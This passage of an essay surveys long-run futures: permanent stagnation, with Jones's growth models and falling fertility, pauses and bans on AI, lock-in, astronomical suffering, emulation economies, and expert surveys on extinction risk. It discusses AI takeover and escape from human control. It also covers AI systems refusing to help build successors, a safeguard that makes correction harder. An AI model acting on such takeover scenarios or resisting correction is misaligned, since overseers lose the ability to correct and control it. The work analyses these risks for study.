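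A collapse would be permanent only if something stopped the survivors from ever rebuilding. Every collapse so far has been local, and other societies carried on. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a global collapse that people would survive but never recover from. The possible causes he suggests are the loss of some critical resource, a degenerating gene pool, and a discovery that lets tiny groups wreck any civilisation and can't be forgotten. Coal near the surface might be such a resource, since survivors couldn't easily dig deep mines. But running out of it would probably only slow recovery, because people can also burn wood and use water power.

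A plateau is more likely to last, because it is compatible with a complete standstill. But something has to keep civilisation there, and the laws of physics seem to allow much more advanced technology than we have now. Difficulty alone isn't enough either, because a long series of hard but feasible steps only delays progress. A technical obstacle would have to be something people can't break into steps, such as an enormously complex machine that fails if any part is wrong and that nobody can test piece by piece. Obstacles of this kind would also have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike. More plausibly, people might run short of new ideas, or somebody might stop them from pursuing the ideas they have.

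### Running short of ideas

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that discoveries get harder over time. Einstein transformed physics in 1905 while working as a patent clerk, whereas the Large Hadron Collider cost about $5 billion and involved thousands of people. MacAskill estimates that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, while productivity has grown no faster than before. A review of the book, *My take on What We Owe the Future*, agrees that discoveries get harder but doubts that they have become 500 times harder. It argues that economic statistics miss much of what the internet has added, and that a new field such as deep learning brings a fresh supply of easy discoveries.

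So far the world has made up for harder discoveries by adding researchers. The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, worked out what happens if their number shrinks instead. In his simplest models everyone comes up with ideas while working. Let A be the stock of ideas, Ȧ the rate at which people add to it, L the number of people and α a constant. The stock then grows at the rate

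Ȧ/A = αLA^(−β),

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, doubling the stock of ideas cuts the growth rate that a given number of people can achieve to an eighth.

Now let the population shrink at a steady rate η, so that after t years it has fallen from L0 to L0e^(−ηt). Multiplying both sides of the equation by A^β and integrating over time gives

A^β = A0^β + (βαL0/η)(1 − e^(−ηt)).

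The last bracket gets closer and closer to 1. Since present growth, g0, equals αL0A0^(−β), the stock of ideas levels off at

A0(1 + βg0/η)^(1/β).

If knowledge now grows 1% a year, the population shrinks by 0.5% a year and β is 3, knowledge levels off at 7^(1/3), or about 1.9, times its present level. It gets halfway to that limit in about 86 years, and living standards follow the same path. If ideas did not get harder to find, knowledge would still level off, but at about 7.4 times its present level. With β at 3 and a constant population, knowledge would grow without limit but very slowly, increasing less than sevenfold in ten thousand years.

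A shrinking population is a realistic assumption. Dean Spears told the podcast Clearer Thinking that women now have 2.3 children on average worldwide, down from around six in 1800. UN demographers expect the average to reach two in 2064 and the world's population to peak in 2084. The peak could come sooner if the UN's forecasts are too high. The UN predicted 350,000 births in South Korea for 2023, but the actual number was 230,000, according to Derek Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*.

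In Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson now predicts that, by default, there will be several centuries of economic decline and a pause in innovation, starting in about forty years. He thinks human-level AI could arrive before then, but that this is unlikely. He expects the pause to end eventually because insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, would keep growing until the world's population rose again, much as Christians came to dominate a declining Roman Empire. Those groups might discard many of the values and inventions that people cherish today.

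Falling fertility would not by itself cause permanent stagnation, because a population that never stops shrinking dies out. At a decline of 0.5% a year, eight billion people would become one billion in about 400 years and a million in about 1,800, and the last person would die in under 5,000. If the decline stopped before then, knowledge would again grow without limit, however slowly. Under Jones's formula, then, stagnation could last for centuries or a few thousand years before ending in recovery or extinction.

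Jones did find one way a society could become trapped in stagnation. In a fuller version of the model, parents have fewer children than would be best for society because they don't consider the ideas those children would contribute. A government can correct this with subsidies, after which both population and knowledge grow indefinitely. But if it waits until productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, an extra child's ideas are worth so little that even the best policy lets the population dwindle. This trap depends on the preferences of people in the model, so a later generation that wanted big families for their own sake would escape it.

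### Researchers nobody has to raise

Jones recognises that AI could remove the limit, because the researchers in his equation need not be people. If the effective number of researchers, human and artificial, grows at a rate m, knowledge eventually grows at a rate m/β. With β at 3, keeping knowledge growing by 1% a year takes 3% more researchers every year. AI could easily meet that requirement while its running costs keep falling so fast. Even a fixed number of AI researchers would remove the limit, as long as somebody kept them running.

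AI already does some of this work, though it is still weak at judgment. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the parts of a job that machines can't yet do "weak links". Each person has access to 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s but isn't 100 million times more productive, partly because a person still has to decide which hypothesis to test. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) draws on that paper and predicts little extra growth in the medium term.

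Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much weak links matter. They assume that every task is essential, so doing some tasks extremely well can't make up for doing others slowly. Under that assumption, if AI took over half of the work people are now paid for and did it infinitely well, output would rise by less than a fifth, because the remaining work would limit it.

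Long-run growth in their model depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth explodes, and it does so by around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth speeds up for some decades and then falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve at those tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to weak links of this kind.

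Growth of even 0.5% a year is not permanent stagnation. It doubles output every 139 years, and over 6,000 years it would multiply output by about ten trillion, if physics allowed. The dispute about weak links is mostly about whether AI transforms the economy in ten years or a hundred. That matters a great deal to people alive now but hardly affects whether humanity ever reaches maturity. However, Jones and Tonetti assume that the population grows by 1% a year. If it shrank while some tasks still needed people, research might dwindle again, and the limit would return at a higher level.

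A shortage of energy or laboratories could slow AI researchers in a similar way. If experiments take up a fifth of a project's time and AI does the rest instantly, research goes only five times as fast. But this limits only the speed of research, and a civilisation with a billion years ahead of it can tolerate slower progress. Knowledge would have a ceiling again only if something essential to research dwindled towards nothing or became unavailable, which regulation could cause much faster than a shortage could.

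### Stopping progress on purpose

A ban on only some technology could do most of the damage of a total ban. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 if they had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, even if the machines they already used had kept improving. On more cautious assumptions, they would have lost 57%.

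But to cause permanent stagnation, a ban has to be worldwide and never end. Bostrom asks how enough people would come to want it, how it would bind every country and underground group, and how it would survive for tens of thousands of years. Suppose that each of about 190 countries had only a one in a thousand chance of breaking the ban in any year. If those chances were independent, the probability that none of them broke it within a decade would be

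0.999^1900 ≈ 15%.

Inspections and threats would improve these odds, but every later generation would have to keep them up.

A temporary pause carries much less risk of stagnation. If AI developers stopped for ten years so that safety research could catch up, humanity would reach maturity at most about ten years later, because the researchers, chip factories and knowledge would still be there. The danger is that nobody would be able to lift the pause. Its terms might require something impossible, such as proof that no AI will ever do harm, or the agency that enforced it might always find a reason to extend it. A pause with an end date, or with a condition that developers can meet, is less likely to become permanent.

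A permanent ban on only superintelligence is harder to classify, because medicine, energy and space travel could keep improving. But Bostrom expects a mature civilisation to be able to build superintelligent minds, so a world that never gained that ability would probably count as stagnant, however pleasant it was. If the population were shrinking, the ban would also rule out the most obvious replacement for the researchers lost to that decline.

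In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify and avoid the dangerous ones. He also warns that totalitarian control makes some people want to destroy civilisation. If so, a ban that relied on watching everyone might end in collapse, and people would have given up their freedom without gaining stability.

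A world dictatorship could block change without needing anyone's consent. AI could help it last, and Bostrom mentions that a regime might also use drugs to alter its subjects' minds. But these tools are themselves advanced technology. A regime that had superintelligent AI and refused to let it do research would probably still count as technologically mature, so its rule would be a flawed realization rather than stagnation. To cause stagnation, a regime would need AI that was able to police the world for ever but unable to invent much. Since AI can already do some research, that range of ability looks narrow.

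### Stopping progress by accident

An AI disaster might destroy civilisation but leave survivors. If the AI kept working and continued to develop technology, Earth-originating intelligent life would not have stagnated, though people would have lost control. If the AI stopped working when the power stations failed, the survivors could rebuild civilisation.

Survivors of an AI disaster might rebuild until they could make AI again, and then suffer the same disaster. AI is a more plausible cause of repeated collapse than most, because any civilisation that keeps advancing will probably develop it at some point, and for the same reasons. But for the cycle to continue, each disaster would have to stop short of extinction, and each new civilisation would have to fail to learn how to avoid the next one. A single civilisation that found records of an earlier disaster, or happened to develop AI more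 slowly, might break the cycle.

Progress could also stop because people lose the skills it depends on. If they leave research to AI for two centuries, hardly anyone may be able to do it unaided. Progress would continue while the AI worked, but it could end if a war, for example, destroyed the factories that make the AI's chips and nobody knew how to rebuild them.

Jones mentions that Tasmania's stock of technology declined over thousands of years, and that the small population of Flinders Island died out. Adding a little forgetting to his model can stop knowledge from growing. Suppose that a constant population forgets 0.1% of what it knows each year and currently discovers 1.1%, for a net gain of 1%. With β at 3, the discovery rate falls as knowledge accumulates, until it only matches the rate of forgetting. Knowledge then levels off at 11^(1/3), or about 2.2, times its present stock.

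Forgetting could cause a true plateau without a tyrant or a ban, but only if it continued despite libraries and digital archives, which Tasmania didn't have. Every generation has to learn its skills from scratch, so people can relearn a lost skill if good instructions survive. Forgetting therefore seems more likely to slow a recovery than to prevent one.

### How likely, and how long

MacAskill gave stagnation this century a probability of 35%, more than any other path he considered. He defined stagnation as economic growth slowing without a global catastrophe, a much weaker condition than Bostrom's. *My take on What We Owe the Future*, a review of MacAskill's book, put the probability at 5%, as did a group of five forecasters that included the reviewer.

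Much of the gap comes from different forecasts about AI. The reviewer saw an 80% chance that AI would transform the world by 2100, whereas MacAskill's figures imply about 33%. The reviewer's forecast therefore leaves at most a 20% chance of stagnation. If AI doesn't transform the world, MacAskill's figures imply a 52% chance of stagnation, compared with the reviewer's 25%, partly because the reviewer expects some country to try human cloning or genetic enhancement if growth falters. AI has advanced so much since 2022 that the reviewer's lower overall figure now looks more accurate.

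MacAskill also argued that stagnation could last a long time. Even someone who is 90% sure that it would be over in two centuries, and gives a 10% chance to ten thousand years, should expect it to last

(0.9 × 200) + (0.1 × 10,000) = 1,180 years on average.

Nearly all of that comes from the 10%. The reviewer's own average is 600 years, with less than a 2% chance of ten thousand or more, because a single country could end the stagnation by restarting progress. MacAskill worries that a single global culture, or a world government, might turn against science everywhere at once. The reviewer replies that the world would also have to stay that uniform for thousands of years, without new technology to enforce it. The chance of a ten-thousand-year stagnation starting this century is below 0.1% on the reviewer's figures, and 3.5% on MacAskill's illustration, taken at face value. On either estimate,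 permanent stagnation must be less likely still.

### What a long plateau would risk

Even a stagnation that people could eventually end might do permanent harm, because something else might kill them first. They would still have nuclear weapons and the means to engineer diseases. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. Hovering would burn less fuel, but the rocket would eventually run out and crash, so it does better to keep climbing until it escapes the Earth's gravity.

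The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. At that rate, the chance of dying out during a 600-year stagnation is

1 − 0.999^600 ≈ 45%,

and over 1,180 years it is about 69%. The rate is only an assumption, but even one ten times lower would add up over tens of thousands of years. A civilisation that never learned to leave the Earth would in any case die with it.

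Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell have turned this into a formal argument for faster growth. Faster progress shortens the time a civilisation spends at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer, and so more willing to give up some consumption for safety. The danger may therefore rise at first and fall later, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

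That works for dangers that build up over time, such as the yearly chance of a nuclear war, but less well for the danger of taking one particular step. If the first superintelligence is likely to be misaligned, building it sooner gives people less time to prepare and doesn't make the step safer. The reviewer of MacAskill's book, who put the chance of an AI takeover this century at 35%, therefore thought speeding up AI was bad and speeding up technology in general was roughly neutral.

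A pause in AI development is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than it raises the risk from other dangers. Suppose that those other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that safe, advanced AI would eliminate them. A ten-year pause then adds about one percentage point of risk, and a century-long pause adds nearly ten. A permanent ban would leave humanity about a thousand years on average, unless people found other ways to reduce the yearly risk. Someone who mainly wants humanity to last would therefore prefer a ban only if building advanced AI would almost certainly end in disaster.

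## What each outcome requires, and how the outcomes overlap

A permanent ban on advanced AI would prevent an AI takeover but might cause permanent stagnation. Many measures involve trade-offs like this, because removing the conditions for one outcome can create the conditions for another.

| Outcome | Technology needed | Whose goals or failures drive it | Must digital minds be conscious? | Must one actor dominate? | What makes it permanent |
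|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | AI that can kill everyone, or take over and use up what people live on | A misaligned AI, people who misuse AI, or careless competition | No | No | Death itself |
| Disempowerment or dictatorship | AI that can replace workers, officials and soldiers | A misaligned AI, a would-be dictator, or competition that nobody controls | No | For a world dictatorship, yes; for gradual disempowerment, no | Loyal AI, or people's inability to take power back |
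| Astronomical suffering | Vast computing power or space settlement | Rulers who are indifferent, cruel or slightly misaligned, or rivals whose bargains fail | Usually; wild animals are the main exception | No | It need not be permanent, but lock-in would prolong it |
| Emulation economy | Cheap brain emulation, while other AI is weak or banned | Employers and ems in free competition | No, but em lives probably matter only if ems are conscious | No, and a dominant actor could prevent it | Competition that nobody has the power to regulate |
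| Permanent stagnation | None beyond today's, though a ban might need better surveillance | Rulers who ban progress, a shrinking population, or survivors who can't rebuild | No | Only for some bans; a lasting treaty might be enough | Something that blocks progress for as long as civilisation lasts |

### What keeps a bad future going

Extinction needs nothing to sustain it, though an AI that had stored human brain scans could perhaps bring people back if its goals led it to. Every other outcome lasts only while something keeps it going. For example, a dictator has to stay in power, and a ban on technology needs willing enforcers in every generation.

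Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes several ways advanced technology could keep a society from changing. People could choose the values of their children and machines, so new generations would no longer bring different ones. They could also alter themselves. A religious zealot, for example, might choose to become incapable of doubt. Once a civilisation had discovered all the major technologies, no new invention could unseat the people in power. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles one first could hold it indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds irrevocable threats, such as a commitment to retaliate even if doing so also hurts the retaliating country.

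A reader of Forethought's essay objected that several undying institutions with conflicting values might fight forever, and that natural selection would then keep changing which values survived. This is a good objection if attackers can win, but it is weaker if there is a single world power or if defence is as easy as Forethought supposes.

Lock-in can happen without anyone intending it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that in 2050 AI systems might still be allocating resources according to the values of 2026, even though people have since changed their minds.

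These mechanisms could preserve a very good society as well as a cruel one. But they would do little to preserve stagnation, because nearly all of them need technology that a stagnant civilisation would lack.

### Progress, consciousness and domination

Permanent stagnation requires AI progress to stop, or at least to stay far below what is feasible, while the other outcomes mostly require it to continue. The emulation economy requires progress in some areas and delay in others, because brain emulation has to become cheap before other AI takes the jobs that emulations would do.

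If no computer can ever be conscious, the s-risks that involve digital minds disappear, but a dictator could still torture people, and settlers could still fill other planets with suffering animals. AI could still kill every biological human. Ems could still take people's jobs, but they would probably have no welfare of their own. (Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that a computer system could have welfare without subjective experience.)

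A world dictatorship requires a single dominant actor, whereas the emulation economy Hanson describes requires that nobody has enough power to regulate it. The lack of a dominant actor can also spoil a future that starts well. Bostrom describes a civilisation that reaches technological maturity but splits into factions, which then waste its resources on war or on a race to settle space. He calls this ephemeral realization, a kind of flawed realization.

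### Superintelligence as a cause and a cure of suffering

The effect of a dominant actor on astronomical suffering is harder to predict. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that a superintelligent singleton could prevent almost any suffering it wanted to. Without one, competition might fill the world with overworked uploads, who would be happy only if their happiness was profitable for their employers. Private cruelty is another danger. Players of computer games often kill thousands of characters each, so a popular game whose characters could feel might have far more victims than players.

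Sotala and Gloor argue more generally that many things have to go right for a society to go well, and a single failure can spoil it. Competition pushes society in directions that have little to do with anyone's welfare, so they expect most of the resulting changes to make things worse. They also mention a more hopeful view, that people are "not evil, just lazy". If meat grown from cells became cheaper than meat from factory farms, for instance, the search for efficiency would reduce suffering. I think this reply is fair for goods that people buy, but it doesn't cover cases where the cheapest option still causes suffering.

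A singleton could also cause suffering it didn't want. Sotala and Gloor draw on a psychological theory in which fear and anger prompt specific responses, while joy encourages play, which builds an animal's skills and friendships. An AI that ran a command economy might want its workers to avoid damage but not to build resources of their own, and so might give them fear without joy. This argument is very speculative, because it applies a theory about evolved emotions to software that may need no feelings.

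Good intentions might not be enough to prevent suffering either. An AI that cared only about humans could ignore suffering in its own software. Another might want to fill the universe with happy minds as soon as possible, and use suffering programs to run its space probes because designing better ones would take longer. By one of Bostrom's estimates, 10^14 potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling space. An AI that gave each living person a galaxy, with no rules about what they did there, would leave some of them free to torture. An AI could also learn the wrong lesson from history. In Victorian London, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth feared that it would cause "improper" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain.

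A singleton would prevent astronomical suffering only if it cared about suffering and understood it well. It would also have the kind of power that makes a lasting world dictatorship possible. Several powers that agreed to ban cruelty would be less dangerous than a single ruler, but they would find it harder to enforce the ban on each other.

### Cases that fit several descriptions

Suppose AI kills all humans and then runs its economy on conscious machine workers, many of them miserable. Most people would call this extinction, and it would also be an s-risk if there were enough workers. By Bostrom's definitions, which can count the machines as part of humanity, it would be a flawed realization.

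Sotala and Gloor's terms help describe how bad the workers' situation is. In an astronomical suffering outcome, the suffering of a fraction of the population vastly exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones over the whole of history. If 60% of an AI's workers were miserable for a century, and nearly all of a similar number were happy for the next million years, that would be a net suffering outcome but not a pan-generational one.

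Ems might also survive when biological humans do not. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that keeping people only as uploads might take as little as a trillionth of an AI's eventual resources. He doesn't count willing uploads as dead, so by his definition it would not be extinction if eight billion people died and a thousand lived on as willing uploads.

This assumes that the uploads are conscious. If they aren't, everyone has died, even if the uploads say they are fine. So although extinction doesn't require digital consciousness, we sometimes need to know whether uploads are conscious to tell whether it has happened.

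A dictator who freezes technology belongs in two rows of the table. If the freeze comes before technological maturity and never ends, it is both permanent stagnation and disempowerment. If it comes after maturity, the future can be a flawed realization but not stagnation. If rebels end the regime after 5,000 years and civilisation recovers, it belongs in neither row, even if those years were terrible. Bostrom warns that a government watching everyone on Earth might stop a small group from using a devastating invention, but the surveillance would also give a tyrant the means to stop all progress.

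A plateau that ends in war is hard to classify because no plateau can last for ever. Bostrom's definition of recurrent collapse allows the cycles to end in human extinction if they have gone on for a very long time. So if a nuclear war killed everyone after 300 years without progress, the natural label would be extinction, while after 100 million years it would be stagnation, with no sharp boundary in between. Humanity never reaches maturity in either case, so the choice of label affects how a forecaster divides up the total risk but not how large it is.

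### Outcomes in sequence

If all intelligent life from Earth dies out, none of the other outcomes can follow, except suffering among animals. The death of all humans rules out much less, because the AI that killed them could then build a cruel civilisation.

Permanent stagnation excludes most s-risks, since a civilisation stuck far below technological maturity could not settle the stars or run enormous numbers of digital minds. It also practically excludes Hanson's em economy, because ems that thought 1,000 times faster than people and competed freely would probably discover any feasible technology before long.

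Other outcomes could easily follow one another. People who gradually lost control might later starve when AI-run companies took their farmland. A dictator might use AI to take power and then lose it to the AI. Within a year or two, Hanson's em era could lead to any of the other futures except stagnation. A long period of stagnation could end in extinction.

An early catastrophe also prevents later ones, which affects how to read separate estimates. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of extinction this century and, if humanity survives, a 10% chance of a permanent dictatorship afterwards. The total risk is

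10% + (90% × 10%) = 19%.

Halving the chance of extinction lowers the total to 14.5%, but raises the chance of dictatorship from 9% to 9.5%, because humanity is more likely to survive long enough to face it. Bostrom allows that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. Nobody can currently know that a worse one is certain, so this has little practical use.

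### Better alignment

If AI reliably did what its developers intended, extinction and AI takeover would be less likely. Stagnation would also be less likely, because people would have less reason to ban AI permanently. The same is true of an em economy, since employers who could trust other AI would have little need for copied people. Gradual disempowerment would remain a danger, because owners of obedient AI would still have to keep up with their competitors.

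*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States might guarantee that its AI will never help it trample on other countries. For the guarantee to last through many upgrades, each system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked it. This technique could raise the risk of dictatorship, because a ruler could use it to lock in malicious principles. It would also make mistakes harder to fix, because developers often need to change an AI's goals to prevent accidents.

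Sotala and Gloor expect alignment research to reduce astronomical suffering too, because most people don't want such suffering. DiGiovanni is less sure, since obedient AI could serve a sadist and a nearly aligned AI could turn out worse than an indifferent one. Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simpler, less ambitious fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety criteria. But if the fallback were to reduce suffering, rival AI systems could create suffering to coerce it. A goal such as buying time for people to solve the problem would give them less to exploit.

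### A long pause

A pause would have to be very broad to work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for worldwide limits on computing power and research into algorithms, because progress in either could make up for limits on the other. It argues against delaying the pause, since AI chips would keep spreading and become harder to track.

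*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also favours pausing early. In its model, computing power keeps growing while an AI lab waits, so the lab then moves faster through the later, more dangerous stages and spends less time in them. A 12-month pause at the beginning adds 0.028 to the model's measure of accumulated risk while the lab waits, and subtracts 0.201 afterwards. If the pause starts in month 12.8, the two effects cancel out. A pause that starts later raises the risk, because the lab spends the year holding a more dangerous model. The benefit of an early pause depends on assuming that taking a step twice as fast doesn't make that step more dangerous overall. If it does, catching up could add risk.

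In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom prefers a different timing for many of the cases he models. Developers would move quickly until they had a system capable of superintelligence, then pause briefly before fully deploying it, because safety researchers would learn most by studying the system itself. The better timing depends on how much they would learn at each stage and whether anyone could contain such a system, which can't be determined from either model.

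Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire, several of which would replace one bad outcome with another. Enforcing the pause could move the world towards totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there is less democratic oversight, and make a coup easier. A temporary pause could become a permanent ban and cause stagnation. Hardware could also improve so much during the pause that people could run dangerous models on ordinary computers, and nobody could control their use. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, finds the support for faster AI development in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. But someone who rejects that conclusion, or the paper's focus on people already alive, still has to deal with these side effects.

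A pause would delay most s-risks by delaying the technology behind them. It would also give people time to decide how to treat digital minds, though they might not use that time. If the pause stopped other AI but allowed brain research to continue, it could create the conditions for an em economy.

### Faster brain emulation

Faster progress on emulation would make an em economy more likely, though other AI would still have to be held back or turn out to be surprisingly limited. It would also make stagnation less likely, since ems could do research even if the human population were shrinking.

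Emulation's effect on the risk of extinction is less clear. People might trust ems more than other AI, because an em starts out with a particular person's values, and fast ems could help with alignment research. But knowledge of how brain cells learn could help developers build powerful AI that isn't a copy of anyone. If AI took over, people might be more likely to survive in some form, because uploads take so few resources to store.

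A ruler could use copies of himself to hold on to power, which makes lasting dictatorship more likely. Astronomical suffering also becomes more likely in one respect, because Caviola and Saad's respondents judged brain simulations the type of digital mind most likely to be capable of experience. But an em could say it was in pain in the same words as the person it came from. If its owner let it speak, people would find that harder to dismiss than a warning sign in an unfamiliar kind of software.

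### Legal protection for digital minds

Laws against harming digital minds would mainly reduce suffering that arises as a by-product or from private cruelty. They would do little against a dictator who writes the laws or an AI that has escaped human control. They would also be hard to apply, since Caviola and Saad's respondents expected the public to substantially underestimate how much welfare digital minds can have.

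The respondents disagreed about whether such protection would help or hinder AI safety. Methods for understanding how a model works internally could serve both purposes, and well-aligned AI would need less coercion. But monitoring a conscious AI or shutting it down might harm it. A law against either could also stop developers from controlling a dangerous system, and so make extinction or an AI takeover more likely.

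Giving digital minds the vote would threaten human control more directly. If every copy could vote, whoever could afford the most copies would win elections. The respondents expected moderate public support for basic protection from harm within a decade of the first digital mind, but only limited support for full civil rights. Lawmakers may therefore find it quite easy to protect digital minds from harm without granting them full civil rights.

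Ems would benefit from a right to refuse copying, or from a minimum wage above their running costs. Either would make ems more expensive to employ, so the work could move to countries without such laws.

Another option is to delay creating digital minds. The respondents leaned slightly towards thinking that a moratorium until 2040 would be good. It would give people time to prepare, but it would also delay work on safeguards, and the first digital minds might arrive when more was at stake. A permanent ban on creating digital minds wouldn't by itself cause stagnation, since technological maturity requires only the ability to build them, but a ban on the underlying research might.

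The timing of the laws also matters. DiGiovanni points out that if people settle other stars before they think carefully about their values, the distances between settlements could make it much harder to coordinate on preventing suffering. A law covering every data centre on Earth might then fail to protect most of the minds that will ever exist.

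## What forecasters and surveys say about probability

Forecasters have published many estimates of how likely AI is to kill people or take control from them, but hardly any for astronomical suffering, emulation economies or permanent stagnation. The estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they have been answering different questions.

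### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The most detailed recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Its experts are computer scientists, people in industry, economists and think-tank staff. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, and members of the public. An earlier round, *Wave 2* (2025), had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

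The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' median estimates of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Institute asked respondents to estimate this chance under two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

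| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median estimate for a catastrophe of the same size from any cause by 2100 was 15% if progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of such risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

Without either condition, the experts' figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These figures hint at how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. Suppose that the two scenarios were the only possibilities and that medians combined like ordinary probabilities. If w is the chance of rapid progress, the 2050 figures give

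5w + 1(1 − w) = 2, so w = 25%.

The 2030 figures give about 24%. With a weight of 25%, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be about 4%. In 2025, panellists predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report on that result after readers objected that a forecast of other people's opinions is not the probability of rapid progress.

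A weight of 25% on the rapid scenario now looks too low. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The median expert answer was 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before that round of questions closed. AI that can do days of research work also already exceeds the assistant described in the slow scenario, so the rapid column is probably the better guide.

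The Economist Intelligence Unit classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The panel's median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight, all democracies, would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without that condition, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay about the same. Two more would still be far from a permanent world dictatorship, though they would make one easier to imagine.

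### People who work on existential risk

Specialists in existential risk give higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in the field asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

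The respondents did not all mean the same thing by disempowerment. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was quite likely, though it might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind existed.

One reader complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, asked them to read memos defending those ideas, and then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes soon decided which memos got attention. The complaint was mainly about the poll's result on priorities, in which 43 of the 59 wanted more work on human takeovers that use AI. But selection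 also affects the probability estimates, because people who consider a risk tiny rarely choose to work on it for a living.

An interested audience can give even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees surveyed before an event at Harvard put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50% on average. AI researchers had given a median answer of 5% to nearly the same question.

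### AI researchers

That 5% comes from the best-known survey on the subject, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large numbers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

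The researchers asked a separate group of 661 how likely the same outcome was as a result of people being unable to control advanced AI. This is one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Yet the median estimate was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

Respondents were just as inconsistent about dates. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation until 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. This suggests that many respondents gave quick impressions, and that the difference between 5% and 10% means little.

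Several researchers criticised the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions came from a "doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody would build machines that outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, who took part, regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others pointed out that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously.

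Grace replied that at least one survey should ask researchers directly about extinction. Dietterich's point about the assumption is fair, but it probably doesn't explain the 5%. The question that produced this figure didn't include the assumption, and a question that did include it also had a median of 5% for "extremely bad" results. The sample is a bigger concern, because only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 people invited responded. Grace and colleagues found similar response rates across most groups they could compare, but they could not compare response rates by how worried people were.

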